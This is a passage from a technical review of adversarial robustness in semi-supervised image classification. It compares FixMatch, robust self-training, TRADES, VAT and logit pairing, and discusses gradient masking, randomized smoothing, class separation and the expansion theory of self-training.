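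| Dataset | Method | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | FixMatch | 95.08% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | Robust self-training | 82.65% | 55.94% | 50.68% |
| SVHN | FixMatch | 97.40% | 1.18% | 0.00% |
| SVHN | Robust self-training | 91.07% | 59.92% | 49.12% |
| CIFAR-100 | FixMatch | 59.72% | 0.04% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | Robust self-training | 50.60% | 30.89% | 26.18% |

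Under attack, FixMatch does worse than random guessing, which would get about 10% on CIFAR-10. Ten PGD steps cut its CIFAR-10 accuracy to 0.01%, so its near-certain predictions did not mask the gradients enough to stop the attack. On SVHN, accuracy was 6.70% after ten steps and 0.32% after 40, so a very short attack would have made that model look slightly robust.

The two methods have similar losses. For an image $x$ with pseudo-label $\tilde y$ (or the true label, if there is one), robust self-training minimises

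$$\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x), \tilde y\big) + \beta\, D\big(p(\cdot \mid x, \theta)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot \mid x_{\text{adv}}, \theta)\big),$$

where $D$ is the KL divergence, $\beta$ is a weight and $x_{\text{adv}}$ is an attacked version of $x$. The second term is a consistency penalty. FixMatch has one too, but its random distortions take no account of what the current model finds difficult, while robust self-training runs ten steps of PGD against the current model each time. Robust self-training also takes its pseudo-labels from a finished model and keeps them fixed, whereas FixMatch updates its own as it trains.

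Fixed pseudo-labels can't explain the difference in robustness. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, introduced robust self-training and compared it with ordinary self-training. Both methods were trained on all 50,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images plus 500,000 unlabelled ones. Ordinary self-training, which used fixed pseudo-labels but no adversarial penalty, reached 96.4% accuracy on clean images and 0% under PGD. With the penalty, clean accuracy was 89.7% and accuracy under PGD was 62.5%.

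### Clean error and boundary error

The adversarial penalty in robust self-training comes from TRADES, a method for fully labelled data. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived it from a simple identity:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f) = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f) + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}(f).$$

Here the robust error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}$ is 100% minus robust accuracy, and the natural error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}$ is 100% minus clean accuracy. The boundary error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share of images that the model classifies correctly but that lie within $\varepsilon$ of the decision boundary. In experiments, it is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy.

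FixMatch has a natural error of 4.92% and a boundary error of 95.08% on CIFAR-10, so practically every image it classifies correctly lies within 8/255 of a decision boundary. Boundary error also makes up most of the robust error in models trained to resist attack. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model had 87.30% clean accuracy and 47.04% robust accuracy, so about three-quarters of its robust error was boundary error.

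The boundary error depends on the labels, because it counts only correctly classified images. If we drop that condition, we get a slightly larger quantity, the share of images whose prediction an attacker can change, and measuring it takes no labels at all. Zhang and colleagues turned this into a bound for two classes. Let the sign of $f(x)$ give the predicted class, let $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let $\phi$ be a smooth substitute for counting errors, such as the logistic loss. Then for any $\lambda > 0$,

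$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_{\text{nat}} \le \psi^{-1}\big(\mathcal{R}_\phi(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_\phi\big) + \mathbb{E}\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\varepsilon} \phi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big).$$

$\mathcal{R}_\phi(f)$ is the average of $\phi(f(x)y)$, the stars mark the lowest achievable values, and $\psi^{-1}$ converts excess smooth loss into excess error. The last term is a consistency penalty that does not depend on the label $y$. But the bound holds only for the true maximum over the ball around $x$. If a weak search or a random perturbation replaces the maximum, the right-hand side can be tiny while the robust error is close to 100%.

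With more than two classes, TRADES minimises the classification loss on clean images plus $\beta = 1/\lambda$ times the divergence between the predictions on clean and attacked images. This divergence term is nearly the same as VAT's penalty. Both methods start their search for the attack from a tiny random perturbation. VAT then moves the full distance in one direction, while TRADES takes ten projected steps of 0.007 within an L∞ budget of 0.031 and recomputes the gradient at every step.

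Zhang and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 model with an older method that perturbs images with random Gaussian noise. Its accuracy was 94.64% on clean images and 0.15% under PGD-20. TRADES with $\beta = 6$ reached 84.92% and 56.61%, and extending the attack to 1,000 steps lowered its robust accuracy only to 56.43%. Both methods penalise the difference between the predictions for an image and for a perturbed copy, so this comparison is more direct than the one between FixMatch and robust self-training.

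The penalty lowers clean accuracy. On a smaller network, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 26.53% to 50.64% and reduced clean accuracy from 91.31% to 81.72%. A large enough $\beta$ pushes training towards the perfectly stable but useless classifier that gives every image the same label.

### One step or ten

Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, tested how much the strength of the search matters when most of the data are unlabelled. They kept 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on SVHN, and added up to 32,000 and 60,000 unlabelled training images respectively. The perturbation budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01, about a third as much, on SVHN. They measured robust accuracy with a 20-step gradient attack.

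Their "online-target" method uses VAT's loss on the unlabelled images, with the model's current prediction held constant as the target, and searches for the perturbation with ten PGD steps. The "fixed-target" method gives each unlabelled image a pseudo-label from a classifier trained on the labelled images alone, then runs ordinary adversarial training. UAT++ combines the two. Adversarial training on the labelled images only was at the bottom of the comparison, and a model trained with the true label of every image was at the top.

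| Training | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled images only | 32.5% | 66.0% |
| VAT, adapted to L∞, one step | about 39% | about 81% |
| Online targets, ten steps | about 45% | about 83% |
| UAT++ | 54.1% | 84.4% |
| All images labelled | 55.5% | 86.2% |

The rows marked "about" are calculated from the gains Uesato and colleagues report. The ten-step method beat the labelled-only baseline by 12.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 16.9 on SVHN, and it beat VAT by 6.4 and 1.6. On CIFAR-10, the ten-step method therefore roughly doubled the benefit of the unlabelled images, while on SVHN VAT's single step already achieved most of that benefit. The smaller SVHN budget may explain this, since a single straight step is more accurate over a short distance.

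The comparison tests a modified version of VAT. Miyato and colleagues' power iteration suits the L2 norm, so Uesato and colleagues replaced it with one fast-gradient-sign step of size $\varepsilon$. This baseline may differ from the online-target method in more than the number of steps. Uesato and colleagues' ten-step search attacks the model's most likely class with a loss based on the margin between raw scores, because this worked better for them than maximising the divergence directly. The online-target method also runs full adversarial training on the labelled images. If the VAT baseline did too, which seems likely, its 39% overstates what the consistency penalty would achieve by itself.

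A 20-step attack also overstates the robustness of all these models to some degree. Ye and colleagues reran UAT++ on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, using FixMatch's pseudo-labels, and got a very similar accuracy of 53.67% under PGD-20 but 49.33% under AutoAttack.

The choice of attack matters even more for one of Uesato and colleagues' main results. They trained UAT++ on the full CIFAR-10 training set plus 200,000 unlabelled images from the web, and compared it with the published TRADES model, which has the same number of layers. Under the 20-step attack, UAT++ was 5.07 points more accurate (62.18% against 57.11%). Under a much stronger attack, which targets each wrong class in turn with 20 restarts of 200 steps per class, the lead shrank to 0.77 points (53.35% against 52.58%). Only deeper networks gave a clear improvement under the stronger attack, reaching up to 56.30%.

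The main finding, that unlabelled images can replace most of the labels, holds for L2 perturbations as well as L∞ ones. With L2 perturbations of up to 0.87, training on 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images alone gave a robust accuracy of 32.7%. Adding unlabelled images raised it to 55.2%, compared with 53.9% when training used every label.

### Why fixed pseudo-labels help

Both research groups found that training for consistency with the model's own changing predictions improves robustness less than training on fixed pseudo-labels. Carmon and colleagues made the comparison in an appendix. Their VAT-like method applies the TRADES penalty to the unlabelled images with the same PGD search as robust self-training, but replaces the classification loss on pseudo-labels with an optional entropy penalty, as in the strongest version of VAT. All the models in the table had 50,000 labelled images, and those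 trained with consistency or pseudo-labels also had 500,000 unlabelled ones. The last column is the measured boundary error.

| Network | Training | Entropy weight | Clean | Under PGD | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | Labelled only | – | 81.3% | 52.1% | 29.2 |
| Small | Consistency | 0 | 81.5% | 53.6% | 27.9 |
| Small | Consistency | 0.1 | 77.9% | 52.9% | 25.0 |
| Small | Consistency | 0.6 | 60.0% | 43.4% | 16.6 |
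| Small | Consistency | 3.0 | 19.1% | 15.4% | 3.7 |
| Large | Labelled only (TRADES) | – | 84.9% | 55.4% | 29.5 |
| Large | Consistency | 0 | 83.2% | 56.5% | 26.7 |
| Large | Fixed pseudo-labels | – | 89.7% | 62.5% | 27.2 |

On the large network, adding consistency regularisation to TRADES raised robust accuracy by about one point, while adding fixed pseudo-labels raised it by about seven. Carmon and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference but test neither. The pseudo-labels came from a classifier with 96.0% test accuracy, so they gave the new model a good direct signal. A model in robust training never becomes very accurate on clean images, so its own predictions make poor targets.

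The last column of the table supports this. Taking the pseudo-labels from a better classifier left the boundary error almost unchanged, at 27.2 points against 26.7, and the whole gain came from clean accuracy, which rose by 6.5 points. The consistency penalty was already making the predictions about as stable as they would get, but it did not correct the wrong ones. The better pseudo-labels corrected many of them.

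Entropy minimisation helped VAT on clean images, but here, as its weight rose, the boundary error fell almost to zero and clean accuracy collapsed. The classifier seems to have drifted towards giving the same confident answer for every image, which keeps both penalties low.

Uesato and colleagues saw a related failure. When they let the gradient flow through both the clean and the attacked predictions and used no pseudo-labels, the model learned to give all classes equal probability on the unlabelled images. Treating the clean prediction as a constant, as VAT does, prevented this. Carmon and colleagues tried both versions and saw no difference in performance, perhaps because their 50,000 labels kept the model from collapsing.

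Fixed pseudo-labels don't have to be especially accurate to improve robustness. Uesato and colleagues varied the base classifier's error rate from 7% to 48% and found that robust accuracy hardly changed between 7% and 23%. At 48%, their method still beat baselines that used no unlabelled data by 6.3 points. They argue that training on unlabelled images mainly makes the model's predictions stable around new images, which a wrong label doesn't prevent.

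Both groups also proved that unlabelled data can replace labels in a simple model from earlier work by Schmidt and colleagues. The two classes are round Gaussian clouds in $d$ dimensions, centred at $\theta^*$ and $-\theta^*$. One labelled point is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number needed for a robust one grows roughly as $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$. Uesato and colleagues showed that all but one of these points can be unlabelled. A rough classifier trained on the single labelled point assigns a pseudo-label $\hat y_i = \pm 1$ to each unlabelled point $x_i$, and the final classifier uses the average of $\hat y_i x_i$. If a fraction $c$ of the pseudo-labels is right, this average is roughly $(2c-1)\,\theta^*$ plus noise. Wrong pseudo-labels shorten the average but barely change its direction, and more data reduces the noise.

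In that model, the cluster assumption holds about as well as it can, and every unlabelled point belongs to one of the two classes. Images from the web don't always meet these conditions. Carmon and colleagues mixed their 500,000 images with random ones that rarely showed any CIFAR-10 class, and found that the gain in robust accuracy grew steadily with the share of relevant images. The gain was negligible when no images were relevant, but already noticeable when half were.

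### Random noise followed by a vote

There is one way to get real robustness from consistency under random noise, but it changes how the model makes predictions. Carmon and colleagues replaced the PGD search with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma = 0.25$ on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, a perturbation with a typical L2 length of about 14 on a CIFAR-10 image. At test time, the model classifies thousands of noisy copies of each image and returns the most common answer. Cohen and colleagues had proved in 2019 that no L2 attack smaller than

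$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the result of the vote, where $p$ is a lower confidence bound on the winning class's share of the votes and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Unlike a robust accuracy measured with PGD, this is a guarantee against every attack within the radius, up to a small statistical error.

With 500,000 pseudo-labelled images, the voting model had a clean accuracy of 80.7% and a guaranteed accuracy of 63.8% against L2 attacks of size up to 0.435, which include all L∞ attacks of size up to 2/255. Without the extra images, the guaranteed accuracy was 58.6%. Consistency without pseudo-labels again improved on labelled data alone, but the gain was much smaller than with robust self-training, which was better at every radius.

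These guarantees cover much less than the usual budget of 8/255. Covering that budget would take an L2 radius of about 1.74, but with 10,000 noisy copies per image and the confidence level used here, the formula can't certify a radius above about 0.8, even if the network gives every copy the same label. The guarantees also apply only to the vote across noisy copies. An attacker who targets the underlying network directly, with no added noise, faces a model much closer to the one that scored 0.15% in Zhang and colleagues' test.

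### Penalties that only fool the attack

A consistency penalty on attacked images can also make attacks harder to run without making the model much more robust. The best-known case is adversarial logit pairing, from Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. Logits are a network's raw class scores, before it converts them to probabilities. The method adds a penalty to adversarial training,

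$$J(\theta) + \lambda\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \big\lVert f_\theta(x_i) - f_\theta(\tilde x_i)\big\rVert_2,$$

where $J$ is the classification loss on clean and attacked images, $m$ is the number of images in the batch and $\tilde x_i$ is the attacked version of $x_i$. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy under attack at a budget of 16/255. Adversarial training without the penalty got 3.9%. Their attacks took at most ten steps, and each one tried to make the model output a particular wrong class.

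Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the released ImageNet model at the same budget with up to 1,000 steps. Its accuracy fell to 0.6%, and to 0.1% when any wrong class counted as a success. Raising the number of steps from 20 to 100 in the original evaluation code was enough to reduce accuracy severely. Plots showed that the loss around some images was bumpier than in an undefended network, so gradient steps took longer to find adversarial examples, but they still existed. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but replied that other, unreleased models had produced the figures in their paper, so the test is more direct evidence against the robustness of the released model than against the 27.9% figure.

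Engstrom and colleagues point to two weaknesses in the training. The method fits the labels of clean images as well as attacked ones, and it trains only on attacks aimed at a particular class, which are easier to resist. Fitting clean labels doesn't by itself prevent robustness, since TRADES also does this and is far more robust. The targeted attacks are a more plausible cause of the method's poor robustness. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, confirmed that adversarial training works better with untargeted attacks.

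Mosbach and colleagues also trained their own models with logit pairing and with two methods from Kannan and colleagues that need less computation. *Clean logit pairing* penalises differences between the logits of two random clean images, usually from different classes, and *logit squeezing* penalises large logits. Mosbach and colleagues compared PGD at its default settings with a version that had a tuned step size and up to 10,000 random restarts. The perturbation limits were 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255, twice the usual limit, on CIFAR-10.

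| Training | MNIST, default PGD | MNIST, strongest PGD | CIFAR-10, default PGD | CIFAR-10, strongest PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 5.0% | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 88.0% | 16.0% | 6.7% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 88.9% | 23.6% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training plus pairing | 96.6% | 85.7% | 19.0% | 6.4% |

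The methods that take little compute gave almost no protection, although logit squeezing had looked better than adversarial training on CIFAR-10 under default PGD. Adversarial logit pairing did better. In the results listed under its name, the classification loss used only clean images, so the robustness came from the consistency penalty and its attacked examples. This is close to how TRADES works. However, adding the pairing penalty to full adversarial training made the results slightly worse on both datasets. Mosbach and colleagues were unsure whether the remaining gains were real or appeared only because even their strongest attack was still getting stuck.

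TRADES sometimes masks gradients. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained it repeatedly on CIFAR-100, changing only the random seed. One run had 24.4% accuracy under ten-step PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack, a normal gap. Another had higher accuracy under PGD, 28.7%, but only 10.4% under AutoAttack. The gradient-free Square Attack alone cut the second model's accuracy to 12.2%, a well-known warning sign of masking.

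How often this happens depends on the settings. Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if its accuracy under PGD exceeded its accuracy under Square Attack by at least 8 points. With a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 256 images, all ten runs were unstable at $\beta = 1$, seven at $\beta = 3$ and none at $\beta = 6$. Smaller batches, higher learning rates and more classes also made instability more likely. They attribute the problem to the penalty, which compares one prediction with another instead of with a label. The network can then keep the penalty low by making the loss surface so rugged that the training attack fails. In the unstable run they examined, the model at times classified the attacked training images more accurately than the clean ones, which should never happen if the attack is working.

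The published TRADES model used $\beta = 6$, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from about 57% to 52.58% under Uesato and colleagues' strongest attack, so its robustness is mostly real. But the same loss with other settings can produce a model whose PGD score is nearly three times its true robust accuracy. A PGD score alone is therefore weak evidence of robustness for any method in this family.

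### Robust overfitting and augmented views

Consistency may also help with robust overfitting, a common problem in adversarial training. Late in training, robust accuracy on test images often starts to fall even as clean accuracy continues to improve. Carmon and colleagues saw this when they tried to reproduce TRADES on the labelled CIFAR-10 images. Stopping early gave them 54.1% accuracy under PGD, compared with 47.5% for a model trained to the end of their own schedule. They saw no decline once they added 500,000 unlabelled images.

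Stronger augmentation was a poor substitute for more data in these experiments. Blanking out random patches raised the 47.5% to 51.2%, which was still below the result from early stopping. AutoAugment, a learned set of strong distortions, left it at 47.4%. Both methods had improved accuracy in ordinary training.

Tack, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, were more positive about augmentation and combined it with a consistency penalty. Their method makes two random augmentations of each training image, attacks each one separately, and penalises the difference between the model's predictions for the two attacked versions. They reported that this reduced robust overfitting and raised robust accuracy for several kinds of adversarial training. Random augmentation helps here, unlike in FixMatch's results under attack, but the method still relies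 on adversarial training to supply the worst-case perturbations.

### Robust accuracy with few labels

Robust accuracy falls fairly slowly as labels become scarcer. With 32,000 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images, Uesato and colleagues measured 54.1% under their 20-step attack with 4,000 labels, 51.9% with 2,000 and 47.7% with 1,000. With 500,000 extra images, Carmon and colleagues beat fully supervised training on all 50,000 labels using only 8,000, and fell about two points short of it using 2,000. Their result slightly overstates the method's label efficiency, because the classifier that selected the extra images was trained on all the CIFAR-10 labels.

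In 2024, Ye and colleagues tried to improve on robust self-training by changing the attacked images. Their method runs PGD as usual, then moves the attacked image straight back towards the clean one until it is only a small, fixed margin past the decision boundary. The model trains on both this milder image and the original attacked one. The method also varies the perturbation budget during training, which climbs to 1.25 times 8/255 over the first 70 epochs and then settles at 8/255.

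On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the two changes together raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.68% to 51.21%, and each alone added about 0.2 points. Ye and colleagues also combined them with an earlier method that gives the consistency penalty more weight on images where the clean prediction matches the pseudo-label and the prediction under attack doesn't. This reached 52.00%, the highest figure in their comparison, with 84.61% accuracy on clean images. All the adversarially trained models were within three points of one another, while FixMatch was about 50 points behind.

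The gains were larger on SVHN, where the combination reached 53.21% under AutoAttack and robust self-training 49.12%, but results on that dataset need more care. Robust self-training had 58.39% accuracy under 40-step PGD, more than nine points higher than under AutoAttack. Carmon and colleagues had already found that at a budget of 8/255 their SVHN models kept losing accuracy even after 1,000 PGD steps, and they reported their SVHN results at 4/255 instead. On CIFAR-100, the best model in Ye and colleagues' comparison got 26.39% under AutoAttack, only 0.21 points more than robust self-training.

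## Why does a gap between classes not guarantee robustness?

A gap between classes leaves room for a robust decision boundary, but training may not produce one. Many boundaries fit in the same gap, and some pass very close to the data. Mathematical guarantees for consistency training exist, but they assume consistency under the worst perturbation in a neighbourhood and rely on conditions that real datasets may not meet.

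A decision boundary can run entirely through the empty space between classes and still be very close to every data point in some direction, so a small perturbation can carry an image across it.

### A boundary that touches no data

Take inputs with 1,001 coordinates. The first, $x_1$, is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the remaining 1,000 are always 0. Two classifiers that make no errors on these data are

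$$g_{\text{straight}}(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x_1), \qquad g_{\text{tilted}}(x) = \mathrm{sign}\Big(x_1 + \sum_{j=2}^{1001} x_j\Big).$$

The straight boundary, $x_1 = 0$, withstands any change of less than 1 per coordinate. The tilted one fails when an attacker moves every coordinate by about 0.001 in the same direction, because 1,001 changes of that size add up to 1.

Random noise hardly ever exposes this weakness. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 typically changes each coordinate several times as much as the attack does, but the changes mostly cancel when summed. Their sum has a standard deviation of $0.01\sqrt{1001} \approx 0.32$, so the noise flips the tilted classifier's prediction only about 0.08% of the time.

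More data of the same kind would not help, with or without labels, because both classifiers give identical predictions wherever the extra coordinates are 0. Gradient descent on the classification loss doesn't help much either, because the gradient for each weight is proportional to the coordinate it multiplies, so the 1,000 extra weights stay at their starting values. A consistency penalty can distinguish the classifiers only if its perturbations change the empty coordinates. Distortions that change only $x_1$ affect both scores equally, whereas VAT's search finds the direction in which the extra weights add up.

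Real images occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, suggested that a tilted boundary can separate the classes well on that surface and yet lie very close to the data where it extends beyond the surface. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes this tilt along directions in which the data hardly vary.

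### How far apart are the classes in image datasets?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the gaps between classes in four datasets. For every training and test image, they found the L∞ distance to the nearest training image of a different class. The table gives the smallest distances, followed by twice the usual attack budget. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

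| Dataset | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Twice the usual budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.062 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.062 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.01 |

These figures leave out a few bad examples. SVHN, for instance, contains one image twice with different labels, and Yang and colleagues removed three of its 73,257 training images.

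The gap between classes is compared with twice the budget because a robust classifier needs a margin of $\varepsilon$ around the images on both sides of the boundary. In all four datasets, the gap is larger than $2\varepsilon$. In CIFAR-10, the closest pair of training images from different classes differs by 54 brightness levels in at least one pixel value, while twice the budget of 8/255 is only 16 levels.

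Yang and colleagues then proved that separation makes a robust classifier possible. Suppose that any two classes are at least $2r$ apart, and let the classifier choose the class whose nearest possible member is closest to the input:

$$g(x) = \arg\min_i\, \mathrm{dist}\big(x, \mathcal{X}^{(i)}\big),$$

where $\mathcal{X}^{(i)}$ is the set of all inputs that can occur in class $i$. If an attacker moves an image by less than $r$, it is still less than $r$ from its own class and, by the triangle inequality, more than $r$ from every other class. The prediction therefore stays correct.

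A classifier that assigns each input to the class with the nearest possible image needs to know every image that could occur in each class, which nobody does. A finite training set is a poor substitute, because the nearest training image of the right class may be farther away than the nearest one of a wrong class. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) points out that even if the classes stay apart after each is expanded by $\varepsilon$, their shapes may be so complicated that a classifier to separate them is computationally hard to find.

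Ordinary networks can represent a robust boundary for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Yang and colleagues trained networks robustly with the test images included in the training data, and these reached 99.99% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 99.90% on SVHN. Because the networks could memorise the test images, these results don't show how they would handle new ones.

A classifier that is robust on its training images can be much less robust on new ones. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training gave 93.45% accuracy under ten-step PGD on the training images and 43.51% on the test images. TRADES with $\beta = 6$ gave 91.23% and 48.58%. Yang and colleagues conclude that the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods, which either leave the function too steep around the data or generalise badly. When they added dropout to TRADES, its robust accuracy on the test images rose to 52.32%,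 but the gap narrowed mostly because robust accuracy on the training images fell to 78.81%. With plain adversarial training, dropout didn't improve robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images.

### What the distances leave out

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples, while their theorem concerns whole distributions. The difference matters a lot in high dimensions, where any two photographs are likely to be far apart. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) observe in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* that training examples are all far apart, even when they share a class. The L∞ norm exaggerates this because one very different pixel value makes the distance large. A large minimum distance between samples of different classes is therefore weak evidence that the classes form separate clusters.

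Similar measurements on other data have the same limitation. *OCCAM* (2024) reports that images from different classes of Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, are typically well separated in the feature spaces of three networks, under several norms. A gap between features protects a model only if small pixel changes can't move an image's features across it.

Asking people to label attacked images provides a more direct challenge. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 model with 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, a record at the time. They then asked three members of their own team and the language model GPT-4 to label the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled it. They called an image invalid if fewer than two of the four gave the original label and no person gave it with high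 confidence. They found 727 invalid images, about 7% of the full test set. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the model.

If an attacker can turn a picture of a horse into what people see as a deer by changing each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels, then some images that people would call deer are that close to the horse. Yang and colleagues could not detect this because they compared only the photographs in the dataset. Their theorem still holds, but a classifier with 100% robust accuracy would sometimes have to contradict human judgement. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people label 90.46% of attacked images correctly on average, assuming that they would correctly label every one that the model got right. This is close to the limit of about 90% that they predict for ever-larger models.

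The human study was small, and the participants had designed it. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) gives two more examples. An audience choosing from a short list of classes mostly saw an attacked house as a road and an attacked sea as a mountain. Neither source suggests that changed appearance explains why ordinary classifiers fail. FixMatch's accuracy falls from 95% to zero under attack, far more than could be explained by 7% of the images being invalid. Attacks on robust networks are also more likely to fool people than attacks on ordinary ones.

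### Why training misses the robust boundary

Even when there is a gap between the classes, training can be biased towards a fragile boundary. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) proves this for networks with one hidden layer, under certain assumptions about the data. Once gradient descent with infinitely small steps has driven the training loss to zero, it tends towards a solution that maximises the margin for a given size of the weights. A solution with a large margin in this sense can still have a boundary close to the examples in input space. In the cases covered by the proof, every such solution is fragile even though robust networks exist. In the paper's experiments, a single small perturbation changed the predictions for almost all the examples.

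*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) applies the same approach to data in well-separated clusters, where the cluster assumption should help most. The trained network generalises well to new clean points, but the bias of gradient descent still makes it less robust than it could be. These proofs show that clustered data and high accuracy are not enough to guarantee robustness, but they only cover small networks trained with an ordinary classification loss, so they don't rule out that adding a consistency penalty could fix the problem.

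Too little data can have the same effect. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) considers classes that a flat boundary can separate with a margin of $r$ on each side. For any learning method, there is a dataset of this kind on which the expected robust error is at least a constant times $d/n$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $n$ is the number of examples. By contrast, the number of examples needed for a given clean accuracy doesn't have to grow with the dimension.

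### The expansion condition

Wei and colleagues worked out when self-training with consistency regularisation does find the right classes. They define $\mathcal{B}(x)$ as the set of points within a small distance $r$ of $x$ or of some augmented version of $x$. Two points are neighbours if their sets overlap, and $\mathcal{N}(V)$ contains all the neighbours of points in a set $V$. A class with distribution $P_i$ satisfies $(a,c)$-expansion if

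$$P_i(\mathcal{N}(V)) \ge \min\{c\,P_i(V),\,1\} \quad \text{for every } V \text{ with } P_i(V) \le a.$$

For example, with $c = 6$, the neighbours of any group that makes up 2% of a class must make up at least 12% of that class. The condition excludes small, isolated groups so that labels can spread through the class.

The theory also assumes that the classes are separated. Let $R_{\mathcal{B}}(G)$ be the share of inputs $x$ for which a classifier $G$ changes its prediction somewhere in $\mathcal{B}(x)$. When $G$ gives every input its true label, this share must be below some small number $\mu$.

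Now take a set of pseudo-labels with error rate $\mathrm{Err}_{\text{pl}}$, and train a classifier to minimise a weighted sum of its disagreement with the pseudo-labels and its inconsistency $R_{\mathcal{B}}$. Wei and colleagues prove that the best such classifier has a clean error of at most

$$\frac{2}{c-1}\,\mathrm{Err}_{\text{pl}} + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu.$$

The pseudo-labels must be wrong for less than a third of each class, and expansion must hold with a factor above 3 for sets up to the size of the worst class's errors. The $c$ in the bound can't exceed $1/\bar a$, where $\bar a$ is the worst class's pseudo-label error rate. With $c = 6$, 10% wrong pseudo-labels and $\mu = 0.1\%$, the new classifier's error rate is at most 4.24%, less than half that of the pseudo-labels it learned from.

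The proof starts with a perfectly consistent classifier that has copied the wrong pseudo-labels on some set of points. It must then give the same wrong labels to their neighbours. By expansion, there are so many neighbours that most have correct pseudo-labels, and the classifier disagrees with all of these. It would disagree with fewer pseudo-labels if it classified the original points correctly.

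Expansion doesn't require visible clusters. Wei and colleagues give an example with Gaussian classes in which two points of the same class are much farther apart than the centres of different classes. Grouping the training points by distance would fail, but expansion holds for the full distribution because other possible points always lie between them. To look for evidence of expansion in photographs, they searched all the images a generative model could produce and found correctly classified neighbours of misclassified images. The nearest of 100,000 training images were much farther away.

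This theory assumes, among other things, that the model's predictions are consistent under the worst perturbation. The penalty $R_{\mathcal{B}}$ counts an input as a failure if any point in $\mathcal{B}(x)$ changes the prediction, which none of the practical methods checks exactly. Under this penalty, the tilted boundary from the earlier example fails at every data point once the radius $r$ exceeds an L2 distance of about 0.032. But the radius can be much smaller than an attacker's budget. In the Gaussian example it is $1/(2\sqrt d)$, or about 0.009 for an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image, while a typical point is about 1 away from the centre of its class.

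Extending the result from the full distribution to a finite training set adds another condition. The bound that Wei and colleagues use is small only if, for nearly every training example, the network's predictions stay the same when all its hidden layers are slightly perturbed at once. The bound therefore gives no useful guarantee for a network that fits the data with a steep boundary.

### How much unlabelled data does robustness take?

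The Gaussian model from the work on robust self-training shows how a learner can miss an almost perfect gap. In Carmon and colleagues' version, the two classes have centres $\theta^*$ and $-\theta^*$, each coordinate has noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and the classifier is $\mathrm{sign}(\theta^\top x)$. If $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$, the two error rates are

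$$\text{clean} = Q\!\left(\frac{\theta^{*\top}\theta}{\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert_2}\right), \qquad \text{robust} = Q\!\left(\frac{\theta^{*\top}\theta - \varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_1}{\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert_2}\right).$$

The term $\varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_1$ is the combined effect of moving every coordinate by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight, as in the 1,000-coordinate example. Random errors in the learned weights give the attacker more directions to exploit.

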